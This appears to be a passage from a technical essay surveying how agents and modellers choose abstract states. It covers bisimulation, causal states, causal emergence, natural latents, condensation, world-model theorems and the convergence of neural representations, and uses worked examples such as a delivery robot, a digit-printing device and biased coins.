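The obvious candidate is the complete physical state of the world. In classical physics, the positions and velocities of all particles determine what happens next, so a model with these states is Markov. This model also determines every coarser one, as the neuroscientist Erik Hoel points out in *When the map is better than the territory* (2016).

No agent observes this full state, though, and a partial view of it generally isn't Markov. For example, someone who sees only the particles' positions can't tell which way they are moving. States this detailed may also preserve a record of everything the agent has done, which is why ofer objected to counting goals over them. Physicists have also changed their minds about what the most detailed states are, so an agent with goals defined on those states would have faced an ontological crisis each time.

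The finest-grained state can also be a poor answer to a question about causes. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that reads 20 °C. The exact arrangement of particles in the room is enough to predict the reading. The room's temperature is necessary for the reading, but the exact arrangement isn't, because countless others would produce the same one.

### The coarsest bisimulation

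Every finite MDP has exactly one coarsest bisimulation. Any two bisimulations of the same MDP can be combined into one that merges all the states either of them merges. The combined relation links two states if a chain of steps connects them, where each step joins states that are equivalent under at least one of the two bisimulations. All the states in a chain have the same rewards. Each linked group is a union of classes under each bisimulation, so every step also preserves the probability of reaching any linked group. The combined relation is therefore a bisimulation. If two different bisimulations were both as coarse as possible, combining them would produce a coarser one, which is a contradiction.

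The proof assumes a ground model, a reward and a fixed set of named actions. If the reward is constant, all the states merge into one block. But a partition that is a bisimulation for every possible reward can't merge any states, because for any two states, some reward differs between them.

The right set of states depends on the actions as well as the reward. The delivery robot's log can be left out because its contents don't affect what any action does. Suppose the designers add an action called Wake, which takes the robot from Off to Desk if the log reads LR and otherwise does nothing. The three versions of Off still give the same reward, but the robot can now get from Off to Desk when the log is LR. A log of L can still become LR, while LL can't, so all three versions need separate blocks. Relabelling actions can instead allow states to be merged, as when folding the ten-by-ten grid reduced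 100 cells to 55.

The coarsest bisimulation is the smallest exact model for a particular task and set of abilities, so an agent with a different task or different abilities may need a different model of the same environment.

### Causal states

A modeller with no particular reward in mind could look for the smallest summary of the past that predicts the future as well as possible. Computational mechanics, a field that James Crutchfield and colleagues founded, has a definition of this summary. Two histories $h$ and $h'$ belong to the same causal state if

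$$P(\text{future} \mid h) = P(\text{future} \mid h'),$$

where "future" means the whole sequence of later observations.

For example, suppose a device prints an endless series of 0s and 1s in which every run of 1s has an even length. After an even number of 1s in a row, the device prints 0 or 1 with equal probability. After an odd number, it always prints another 1.

| History ends in | Number of 1s since the last 0 | Chance that the next digit is 1 | Causal state |
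|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | Even |
| 01 | 1 | 1 | Odd |
| 011 | 2 | 1/2 | Even |
| 0111 | 3 | 1 | Odd |

There are infinitely many histories but only two causal states. Each new digit also determines the next causal state, since a 1 switches between Even and Odd and a 0 leaves the device in Even. Remembering the last few digits works less well. Someone who remembers ten has far more than two states to track, and after ten 1s in a row still doesn't know whether the length of the run so far is even or odd.

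The causal states are the coarsest summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past does. If any summary that predicts this well gives two histories the same label, both histories must have the same probabilities for the future, so they belong to the same causal state. Every such summary therefore either matches the causal states or splits them further. Zhang and colleagues credit Cosma Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001) with proving this result and showing that a finite set of causal states is unique except for the names of the states.

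The modeller still has to choose what to predict. Suppose the device also has a lamp that is on at every second step. A modeller who records only the digits needs the states Even and Odd, while one who records only the lamp needs On and Off. Neither division is coarser than the other. Recording both requires four causal states, and recording nothing requires one.

Causal states need not match the parts of the mechanism either. Zhang and colleagues note that a process with hidden states can have infinitely many causal states if the current hidden state and the next output don't determine the next hidden state. An observer who wants to predict such a process perfectly may need more states than the process itself has.

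Zhang and colleagues also describe causal states as equivalent to the coarsest bisimulation. This can be true only if the definition of bisimulation requires bisimilar histories to predict the same observations. Ordinary bisimulation does not require this, so under a constant reward it merges Even with Odd, although they predict different digits.

### What an agent's sensors can distinguish

*The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent* similarly treats two states of the world as equivalent for an agent if, for every sequence of actions, both give the same probabilities for the agent's future sensor readings.

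Suppose the delivery robot has a single sensor, which shows whether it is at the desk. Its world then has four states. Desk is one, because the sensor is on there. Room is another, because action L turns the sensor on at the next step, and Start is a third, because turning it on from there takes two steps. Window and all the versions of Off make up the fourth, because nothing the robot does there will ever turn the sensor on, so this robot can't distinguish being shut down from standing at the window. A sensor that showed the robot's location would give five states, and with no sensor there would be only one, no matter how much the robot's actions changed the building.

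The agent's own states may not be enough for an outside observer. In the paper's example, an agent can watch five world states but can't influence them.

| World state | Sensor reading | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 2 or 3, equally likely |
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 4 |
| 5 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 5 |

If the agent starts in state 1, 4 or 5, its sensor readings look like an endless series of fair coin tosses, so it can't tell these states apart. But if a modeller merges them, the merged state has no definite next state, because 1 leads to 2 or 3 while 4 and 5 stay where they are. An observer who knows how the world works would separate 1 from 4 and 5. This finer division is in effect the coarsest bisimulation, with sensor readings in place of rewards.

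The paper proves that, under some technical conditions on the world and the sensors, the agent can still always invent rules for its coarser states that reproduce its readings exactly. In the example, the agent could suppose that the merged state always leads to 2 or 3, or that it always leads back to itself. The sensors therefore determine which states the agent can distinguish, but not the laws that connect those states.

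### Agents with limited memory

An agent may also lack the memory to use a difference. Nixon (2026), in *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, probes partly observed environments with small programs called finite-state controllers. Each controller has at most $m$ internal states. It chooses an action based on its internal state, receives an observation and updates that state.

The modeller first fixes a family of controllers and a number of steps $T$. Two observation histories of equal length are equivalent if, for every controller in the family, they give the same probabilities for all the remaining observations. Nixon shows that merging equivalent histories has the following results:

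- The transition probabilities of the merged model don't depend on the weights.
- Every controller in the family gets the same probabilities of observations as in the original environment.
- Among models built from histories that achieve this, the merged model has the fewest classes, and it is unique apart from the names of its states.

The title refers to a classical theorem about formal languages. The smallest machine that recognises a language reaches the same state after two different beginnings of a string if no ending would make one acceptable and the other not. In Nixon's version, a controller interacting with the environment takes the place of the ending.

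The result depends on the chosen family, and a larger family can split states but never merge them. Nixon calculated the number of states in Tiger, a standard test problem in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and the agent can listen or open a door. The controllers in the table have a single internal state and don't randomise.

| Steps | Histories | States for controllers with a clock | States for controllers without one |
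|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31 | 16 | 11 |
| 10 | 2,047 | 1,024 | 56 |

A controller with a clock can listen at the first step and open a door at the second without using memory. At ten steps, allowing a clock multiplies the number of states by about 18. At four steps, allowing a second internal state instead of a clock raises the number from 11 to 16.

The theorem identifies the smallest model but gives no fast way to find or use it. In Nixon's ten-step test, planning took about one second with the original histories and about twenty minutes with the merged ones.

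The exact guarantee covers every objective that depends only on the record of observations and actions. It doesn't cover rewards that depend on hidden states. For instance, suppose an agent sees whether a lamp is on, and then its sensor fails permanently. At each later step it can wait or press a button that toggles the lamp. No controller will see anything more, so the histories "saw it on" and "saw it off" count as equivalent. If the agent gets a reward whenever the lamp is on, a controller with two internal states can always get the lamp on and keep it on, by pressing the button once if it saw the lamp off and waiting at all other steps. But if the merged model gives the two histories equal weights, the lamp is on with probability 1/2 whatever the agent does, so pressing the button seems to make no difference.

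For hidden rewards, Nixon offers a limit on the error instead,

$$L \times T \times \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference between the predictions of merged histories, and $L$ measures how fast the expected reward can change as those predictions change. In the lamp example the predictions are identical but the rewards differ, so no finite $L$ works. In Tiger, opening the right door usually pays 10, opening the wrong one costs 100 and listening costs 1. Nixon sets $L$ at 110 for these rewards and calls the resulting bound vacuous. The merged models lost no reward in Nixon's exact Tiger tests, but the best plan there was to listen at every step, so the tests say little about harder cases.

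### The scale at which causes are strongest

Hoel's theory of causal emergence tries to find the right scale without using a reward or an agent's sensors. It compares scales by their effective information, or EI. Imagine that someone sets a system to each of its $n$ states equally often and observes the next state. Effective information is the number of bits that the chosen state provides about the next one:

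$$\text{EI} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} D\big(p(\cdot \mid s_i)\,\|\,\bar p\big).$$

Here $\bar p$ is the average of the $n$ next-state distributions, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence with logarithms to base 2. EI is high when each state has a predictable effect that few other states share. Setting a merged state means setting each of its members equally often.

Hoel gives a family of examples of different sizes. In the one with four states, a, b and c each lead to a, b or c with probability 1/3, and d always stays at d. On average, all four next states are equally likely. Setting the system to d provides $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, and setting it to a, b or c provides only $\log_2 (4/3) \approx 0.415$ bits, so

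$$\text{EI} = \frac{3 \times 0.415 + 2}{4} \approx 0.81 \text{ bits}.$$

Merging a, b and c leaves two states, each followed only by itself, and the EI is 1 bit. The coarser model has a higher EI than the original, which Hoel calls causal emergence. With seven interchangeable states instead of three, merging them raises EI from 0.54 bits to 1.

In this example, the whole increase in EI comes from changing how often each state is set. Setting all four states equally often puts the system in the group of three 75 per cent of the time, while setting the two merged states equally often puts it there 50 per cent of the time. The merged model's EI is also 0.81 if it keeps the 75 per cent, and the detailed model's EI is also 1 if d is set half the time.

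The computer scientist Scott Aaronson criticised the theory in a blog post, *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*. According to *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022), Aaronson pointed out that the coarser model has no advantage in overall effective information if each state is weighted by how often the system visits it. The paper replies that single transitions can still become more informative in the coarser model, and that other measures of causation favour coarser models. Hoel's blog post *a primer on causal emergence* argues that Aaronson misunderstood the theory.

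Hoel also defends equal weights directly. He argues that if the weights had to agree across scales, a study of a light switch would have to weight the switch and the bulb by their atoms, which no scientist would do. This is a good reason not to copy the weights from the finest scale, but it doesn't show that equal weights are correct at every other scale. As with goals, equal weights are a problem because the result depends on what counts as one case.

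Another objection is that a high EI doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. Suppose state a now leads to d with probability 0.1 and otherwise to a, b or c as before. Merging a, b and c still gives the highest EI of all 15 partitions, 0.89 bits compared with 0.73 for the detailed model. But the effect of setting the system to the merged state now depends on which of the three original states it is in. The chance of reaching d is 0.1 from a and zero from b or c, while the merged model gives 1/30 for all three.

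*Causal Emergence* (2022) criticizes Hoel's 2016 paper for using coarse variables that make interventions ambiguous, as total cholesterol did. It also shows that leaving out variables before merging can give a different result from leaving them out afterward. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) notes that the original theory chose the scale by EI alone, without considering whether the coarse dynamics were closed. Later versions of the theory also require the coarse states to predict the fine ones to a set accuracy.

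The best scale also depends on who intervenes. By Hoel's measure, a light dial with 256 distinguishable settings, each with its own brightness, has 8 bits of effective information, while an ordinary switch has 1. *Causal Geometry* (2020) finds that a smooth dimmer scores higher than a switch only if the errors in setting it and in its effects are small. With large errors, the intermediate positions are useless and the switch scores higher. The best description of the same lamp is therefore finer for someone who can set it precisely.

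*A Law of Emergence* (2025) claims that EI peaks at an intermediate scale in systems with local interactions, and calls this the natural scale. But it describes its measure as centred on the experimenter, so the location of the peak could depend on the experimenter's abilities.

### From one best scale to several

In his 2025 revision, Hoel stops looking for a single best scale. One reason is that systems such as computers seem to work at several scales at once, from circuits to machine code to the operating system. Another is that EI misses some cases. Suppose eight states form two groups of four, and the system moves at random within its current group. Merging each group into one state gives a simpler and perfectly predictable model, but EI is 1 bit both before and after.

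The revised theory scores each scale by how reliably causes produce their effects and how distinct those effects are. In one version, the score is

$$\frac{\text{EI}}{\log_2 n}.$$

For the eight-state system, it rises from 1/3 to 1 after merging. The theory counts only each scale's improvement over the finer scales, so several scales can contribute. Hoel also discards coarse models that are inconsistent with the detailed one.

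Hoel still recommends equal weights but says that the revised theory can find emergence without them. In the four-state chain, this is true even if the merged model keeps the 75 per cent weight, when it scores 0.81 against 0.41 for the detailed model. But both models have the same EI, so the improvement comes entirely from dividing by a smaller number. In effect, the merged model scores higher because it predicts only the next group, which is easier than predicting the next state.

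*Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) extends the calculation to every possible partition. Even a system with eight states has 4,140 partitions, and most of them make reliable causal relationships noisy. In a five-state example with one source, two states in a cycle and two sinks, only five of the 52 partitions contribute anything. The partition that groups the states into source, cycle and sinks contributes the most. The method assumes that the system has a well-defined finest scale whose probabilities are all known.

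Jansma and Hoel reject both the view that only the finest scale is real and the view that there is "no privileged level of causation". Their results fit well with an intermediate view, that several ways of dividing a system into states are objectively good but most are not. Philosophers had defended versions of this view on other grounds.

In the 1991 essay *Real Patterns*, Daniel Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a complete list. One of his examples is the Game of Life, in which a glider is a group of five live cells that regains its shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Listing every cell of a 100-by-100 board takes 10,000 bits, but if the board contains only a glider, giving the glider's position, direction and phase takes about 18 bits. With the short description, one can also predict the board far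 ahead with almost no calculation.

On a crowded board, predictions about gliders sometimes fail because other patterns get in the way. One observer might accept frequent errors to keep the description very simple, and another might prefer more detail and fewer errors. Dennett thought that both could be describing real patterns, with no further fact about which was correct. The length and error rate of each description don't depend on the observer's opinion.

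Christian List treats each level of description as a set of possible states, with maps from finer levels to coarser ones. A fine level can map to several coarse levels, none of them coarser or finer than another. List argues that facts at a coarse level can be as real as facts at a finer one, and that something can be open at one level but settled at another. In the example with states 2a and 2b, the ground state settles whether action a leads to state 3, but the merged state leaves it open. List uses this idea to argue that people can have genuinely open choices even if physics is deterministic.

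This kind of pluralism still rules out many ways of dividing histories into states. For the device that prints digits, Even and Odd are good states for predicting the digits, and On and Off are good for predicting the lamp. But sorting histories by their last digit is a bad way to predict the digits, because what follows a 1 depends on how many 1s came before it.

But pluralism gives no way to choose between two good divisions into states. The delivery robot's plain and logged models both describe its behaviour exactly, yet they give different answers about how often random goals favour shutting down. Their accuracy gives no reason to prefer either answer.

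## Would different agents settle on the same abstractions?

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that different agents in an environment will often settle on the same division into states, even if the environment allows several good ones. The hypothesis builds on the idea, which Wentworth also described in the AXRP interview, that only a little information about an object reaches things far away from it. In a sealed box of gas, for example, collisions soon scramble the molecular details, so someone who studies one corner learns almost nothing about the opposite corner beyond its temperature. Any agent that wants to predict one part of the box from another therefore has a reason to track temperature, whatever else its model contains.

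Wentworth and Lorell see the way children learn words as evidence that different agents settle on the same abstractions. A child can learn a new word from a handful of examples. Those examples contain too little information to choose among all possible ways of grouping things, so the child must already have a short list of likely meanings.

### Natural latents

To make the hypothesis precise, Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob. Their models give the same probabilities for two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice wants to be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, without knowing which one Bob uses. She can be sure if hers is a natural latent, which means that it meets two conditions:

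- **Mediation.** For anyone who knows the latent variable, $X_1$ gives no further information about $X_2$.
- **Redundancy.** $X_1$ alone determines the latent variable, and so does $X_2$ alone.

Bob's variable only has to satisfy mediation. In Hoel's eight-state system, which moves at random within one of two groups of four, the group is an exact natural latent. The present state $X_1$ and the next state $X_2$ each determine the group, and within a group $X_2$ doesn't depend on $X_1$.

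The proof is short. By redundancy, Alice can calculate her variable as $f_1(X_1)$ or as $f_2(X_2)$, and the results always agree. Let $q$ be the probability that her variable has the value $a$, given that Bob's has the value $b$. Then

$$q = P\big(f_1(X_1) = a \text{ and } f_2(X_2) = a \mid b\big) = P\big(f_1(X_1) = a \mid b\big)\, P\big(f_2(X_2) = a \mid b\big) = q^2.$$

The middle step holds because Bob's variable mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$. Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so each of Alice's possible values has probability 0 or 1 given Bob's value, which means Bob's value determines Alice's. If both variables are natural latents, each determines the other, and they differ only in the names of their values.

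Alice needs redundancy. Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent variable, since it trivially mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$, and Alice's variable would then be a function of his only if $X_1$ determines it. The same goes for $X_2$. She also needs mediation. As a commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's online post pointed out, a constant is a function of every variable Bob could have, but it would give Alice no information.

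The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but it may be hard to find. Bob's variable could be a huge record, and recovering Alice's variable from it could require a long calculation.

### A coin in two batches

Suppose half the coins in a bag land heads 90 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent. Someone draws a coin and tosses it in two equal batches, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Alice's latent variable is the type of coin. It mediates exactly, since the tosses are independent given the type. Redundancy holds only approximately, because an unusual batch can make the wrong type seem more likely.

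Wentworth and Lorell prove a version of the theorem for such cases. Let $\Lambda_A$ and $\Lambda_B$ be the two agents' variables, and let $H$ be the remaining uncertainty in bits, where a fair coin toss has 1 bit. Then

$$H(\Lambda_A \mid \Lambda_B) \le \varepsilon_{\text{med}} + \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2.$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ is the information that $X_1$ and $X_2$ still share once $\Lambda_B$ is known, and $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are the uncertainty about $\Lambda_A$ that remains after seeing $X_1$ and $X_2$ respectively. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives an alternative proof of the theorem using quantities like these. If Bob's variable mediates exactly, the bounds for the coin are as follows.

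| Tosses in each batch | Uncertainty about the type after one batch | Most that Bob's variable can leave open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 bits | 0.94 bits |
| 3 | 0.14 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 9 | 0.005 bits | 0.009 bits |

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, tossed in two batches of 1,000. No batch determines the bias exactly, so they use a coarser variable, the median of the first batch, which shows whether most tosses came up heads. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this median, mainly because of coins that are almost fair. Knowing the bias therefore leaves an average of at most 0.058 bits. The median is not a natural latent, because two batches with mostly heads still share information about how strongly the coin favours heads.

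The table also shows that the result depends on how the agents divide their observations. With single tosses, the theorem barely constrains Bob's model, while with batches of nine it nearly guarantees a translation. Wentworth and Lorell likewise recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500.

A different division can even change what the natural latent is about. Suppose someone draws two coins independently from the bag and tosses each 18 times. If $X_1$ contains the first nine tosses of both coins and $X_2$ the last nine, the pair of types is very nearly a natural latent. If $X_1$ instead contains all the tosses of one coin and $X_2$ all the tosses of the other, they are independent, and a constant is the only exact natural latent. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob have agreed on one division.

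Many pairs of observations have no useful natural latent. An exact natural latent exists only if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given some variable that each determines on its own. A commenter on another of Wentworth and Lorell's posts called it an open question which environments and agents produce many natural latents.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation starts from the questions an agent may have to answer. *Condensation*, an online introduction, explains it with the example of an information desk where clerks keep notebooks, each tagged with one or more questions. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching tag. A set of notebooks is better when the clerk has to fetch less text.

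Suppose there are two questions, each with a 5-bit answer, and 3 of those bits are the same for both.

| How the clerks organise the answers | First question | Second question | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notebook for everything | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| A separate notebook for each question | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A shared notebook and two small ones | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The last arrangement is a perfect condensation, because the clerk never fetches more information than the answers contain. If the other bits are independent, the shared notebook is also a natural latent between the two answers. With more questions, some notebooks can help answer many of them and others only a few, so condensation can describe hierarchies of concepts. But if visitors only asked one question at a time, separate notebooks would work equally well, and the clerks would have no reason to form the shared concept.

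Eisenstat proved that if two sets of latent variables are both close to perfect condensations of the same questions, they approximately correspond. However, a perfect condensation isn't always possible. Suppose the questions are how each of two fair coins landed and whether they match. Any two of the three answers contain 2 bits with no overlap, so sharing latent variables between questions saves nothing. But three separate latent variables contain 3 bits, while all three answers together contain only 2.

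In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat considers a random walk, which moves up or down by one at each step. Someone can summarise the walk by recording its position at some middle point, then at a point within each half, and so on. Two people who choose different points get variables that don't match one to one, but each of one person's variables is nearly determined by a few of the other's. Eisenstat also doubts that the strict conditions fit visual scenes, where large and small features overlap in scale, and would like less artificial examples.

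The questions in this theory play the same role as the division into $X_1$ and $X_2$. *Condensation* acknowledges that factoring observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame on them.

### What an agent's competence reveals

Another approach is to ask what any capable agent must know. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that can pursue many goals in an MDP without rewards. The MDP has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Each goal is a chain of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between such chains. For every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance.

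Richens and colleagues extract the transition probabilities from the agent's choices between incompatible ways to succeed. Suppose a step on a slippery floor succeeds with an unknown probability $p$. The agent presses one of two buttons to commit to either at most $k$ successful steps in 100 attempts or more than $k$. A perfect agent that can't otherwise affect the outcome chooses "more than $k$" when $k$ is low and "at most $k$" when $k$ is high. If it switches at $k = 70$, $p$ is about 0.7.

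In general, the policy determines an estimate $\hat p$ of each transition probability with an error of at most

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $p = 0.7$ and $n = 101$, the error is at most 0.065 for a perfect agent and 0.092 for one that succeeds half as often. For a rare event with $p = 0.001$, even the perfect agent's bound is 0.0045, more than four times $p$, so the agent may know very little about such events. Richens and colleagues also prove that one cannot derive useful bounds from an agent that is optimal only for goals it can reach with its next action.

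This theorem can't show that agents would choose the same states, because the modeller must list the states before anyone can state the goals. The delivery robot can always reach every state if we add a reset action that returns it to Start with an empty log. If its goals mention only locations, its policy reveals how it moves among the five plain states, and it could achieve those goals perfectly without knowing that the log exists. If its goals also mention the log, its policy must reveal the transitions among all seven states. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity (2026)* extends the result to agents that see only part of the environment.

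An agent with a single goal reveals much less. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, imagine an observer who at first considers all possible transition probabilities among $n$ states, under $m$ actions, equally likely. The observer then learns which deterministic, memoryless policy is optimal. If the reward depends on the state and isn't constant, this provides exactly

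$$\log_2 (m^n) = n \log_2 m \text{ bits}$$

of information about the environment.

The proof resembles the swapping argument in the power-seeking theorems, but it swaps transition probabilities instead of rewards. If policy A is best in one environment, any other policy B can be made best by exchanging the transition probabilities of their two actions in each state where they choose differently. B then has exactly the effects in the new environment that A had in the original. Each of the $m^n$ policies is therefore best in an equal share of environments, and ties are too rare to matter.

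For five states and two actions, the optimal policy provides 5 bits of information, whereas a full description of the environment takes 40 independent probabilities. For seven states and the same two actions, the figures are 7 bits and 84 probabilities. The amount of information depends on how the modeller counts states. Harwood and colleagues show that the observer's initial probabilities needn't be uniform, as long as relabelling the actions leaves them unchanged.

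Agents that make identical predictions may store them in different hidden states. Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, studies models that receive actions, produce observations and update a hidden state. There may be no single smallest model to which all the others reduce, and for some simple systems there is none even if the reduction allows small errors.

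A system has only one smallest model if the present state, action and observation always fix the next state, as they do for causal states. It also has only one smallest linear model, a kind whose states are vectors and which allows "negative probabilities". Cifuentes proves that, under certain conditions, both kinds are stable. For linear models of finite size, this means that if two systems behave almost alike, the smallest model of one maps to the smallest model of the other with an error proportional to the difference in behaviour. Cifuentes hopes to apply this to neural networks, which requires assuming that they contain models of these kinds.

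### Do trained networks converge?

Each layer of a neural network represents an input as a list of numbers, and researchers can compare these representations between networks. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. They found that the more capable a language model was, the more its representations of captions resembled vision models' representations of the matching images.

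In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated this test with 1,024 image–text pairs and 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. They identified two distortions. On some measures, longer lists of numbers look more alike by chance. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, which gives deeper networks more chances to score high. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the image–text pairs, repeated the whole comparison and counted only the similarity beyond what the shuffled pairs produced. The table shows how strongly similarity correlated with the language model's capability.

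| Measure | What it compares | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | The overall pattern of similarities among inputs | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | How closely the representations fit after rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which ten inputs are closest to each input | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

More capable networks therefore still matched more closely in which inputs they represented as neighbours, but not in the distances between inputs. Gröger and colleagues concluded that only local neighbourhoods converge.

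*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that these measures differ in two ways at once. Nearest-neighbour measures are local and ignore exact distances, while measures like CKA are global and depend on them. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each representation, it joins all the inputs into one network with the shortest total length of links, then counts the links that the two networks share. After the same correction, agreement on this measure also generally rose with capability.

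When You and colleagues also required the distances to match, the agreement weakened and the trend flattened, both locally and globally. If two representations differ by 1 per cent on the length of a shared link, that link keeps 99 per cent of its weight at their most tolerant setting, 37 per cent at the middle one and practically none at the strictest. So the gradual weakening across settings is better evidence than the low scores at the strict end.

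Two networks can give every input the same nearest neighbours but place those neighbours at different distances. A modeller who merged all inputs within a fixed distance of each other could then get different abstract states from the two networks.

Networks may also agree because of their designs or their training data. *Convergence Without Understanding (2026)* compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that their similarity, measured by CKA, was 0.864 between untrained networks but only 0.612 between trained ones. Similarity that exists before training can't come from learning about the world. Gröger and colleagues found that CKA scores are inflated, so the absolute values are hard to interpret, but network width alone wouldn't explain why training lowered the score.

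The trained models also agreed most on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. *Convergence Without Understanding* attributes their similarity partly to shared architecture and language statistics. Captions add another dependence, because the people who wrote them chose what to mention in each picture. A better test of the natural abstraction hypothesis would compare agents that learned from separate experience of the same environment. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models (2026)* takes a step toward such a test by comparing networks that predict the effects of actions, an area it describes as largely unexplored.

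### Agents with different purposes

Wentworth and Lorell expect natural latents to appeal to agents that must predict some observations from others and can't pass on every detail. But agents with different goals may not need the same predictions. Suppose Alice and Bob both watch every toss of the two coins from the bag, but Alice earns money only by predicting the first coin and Bob only by predicting the second. Alice can ignore the second coin's type and Bob can ignore the first's, so neither needs a variable that mediates between the first nine tosses of both coins and the last nine. The theorem then doesn't apply, and their latent variables may have nothing in common. If Carol earns money by predicting both coins, she needs both types, so her latent variable determines Alice's and Bob's, but neither of theirs determines hers.
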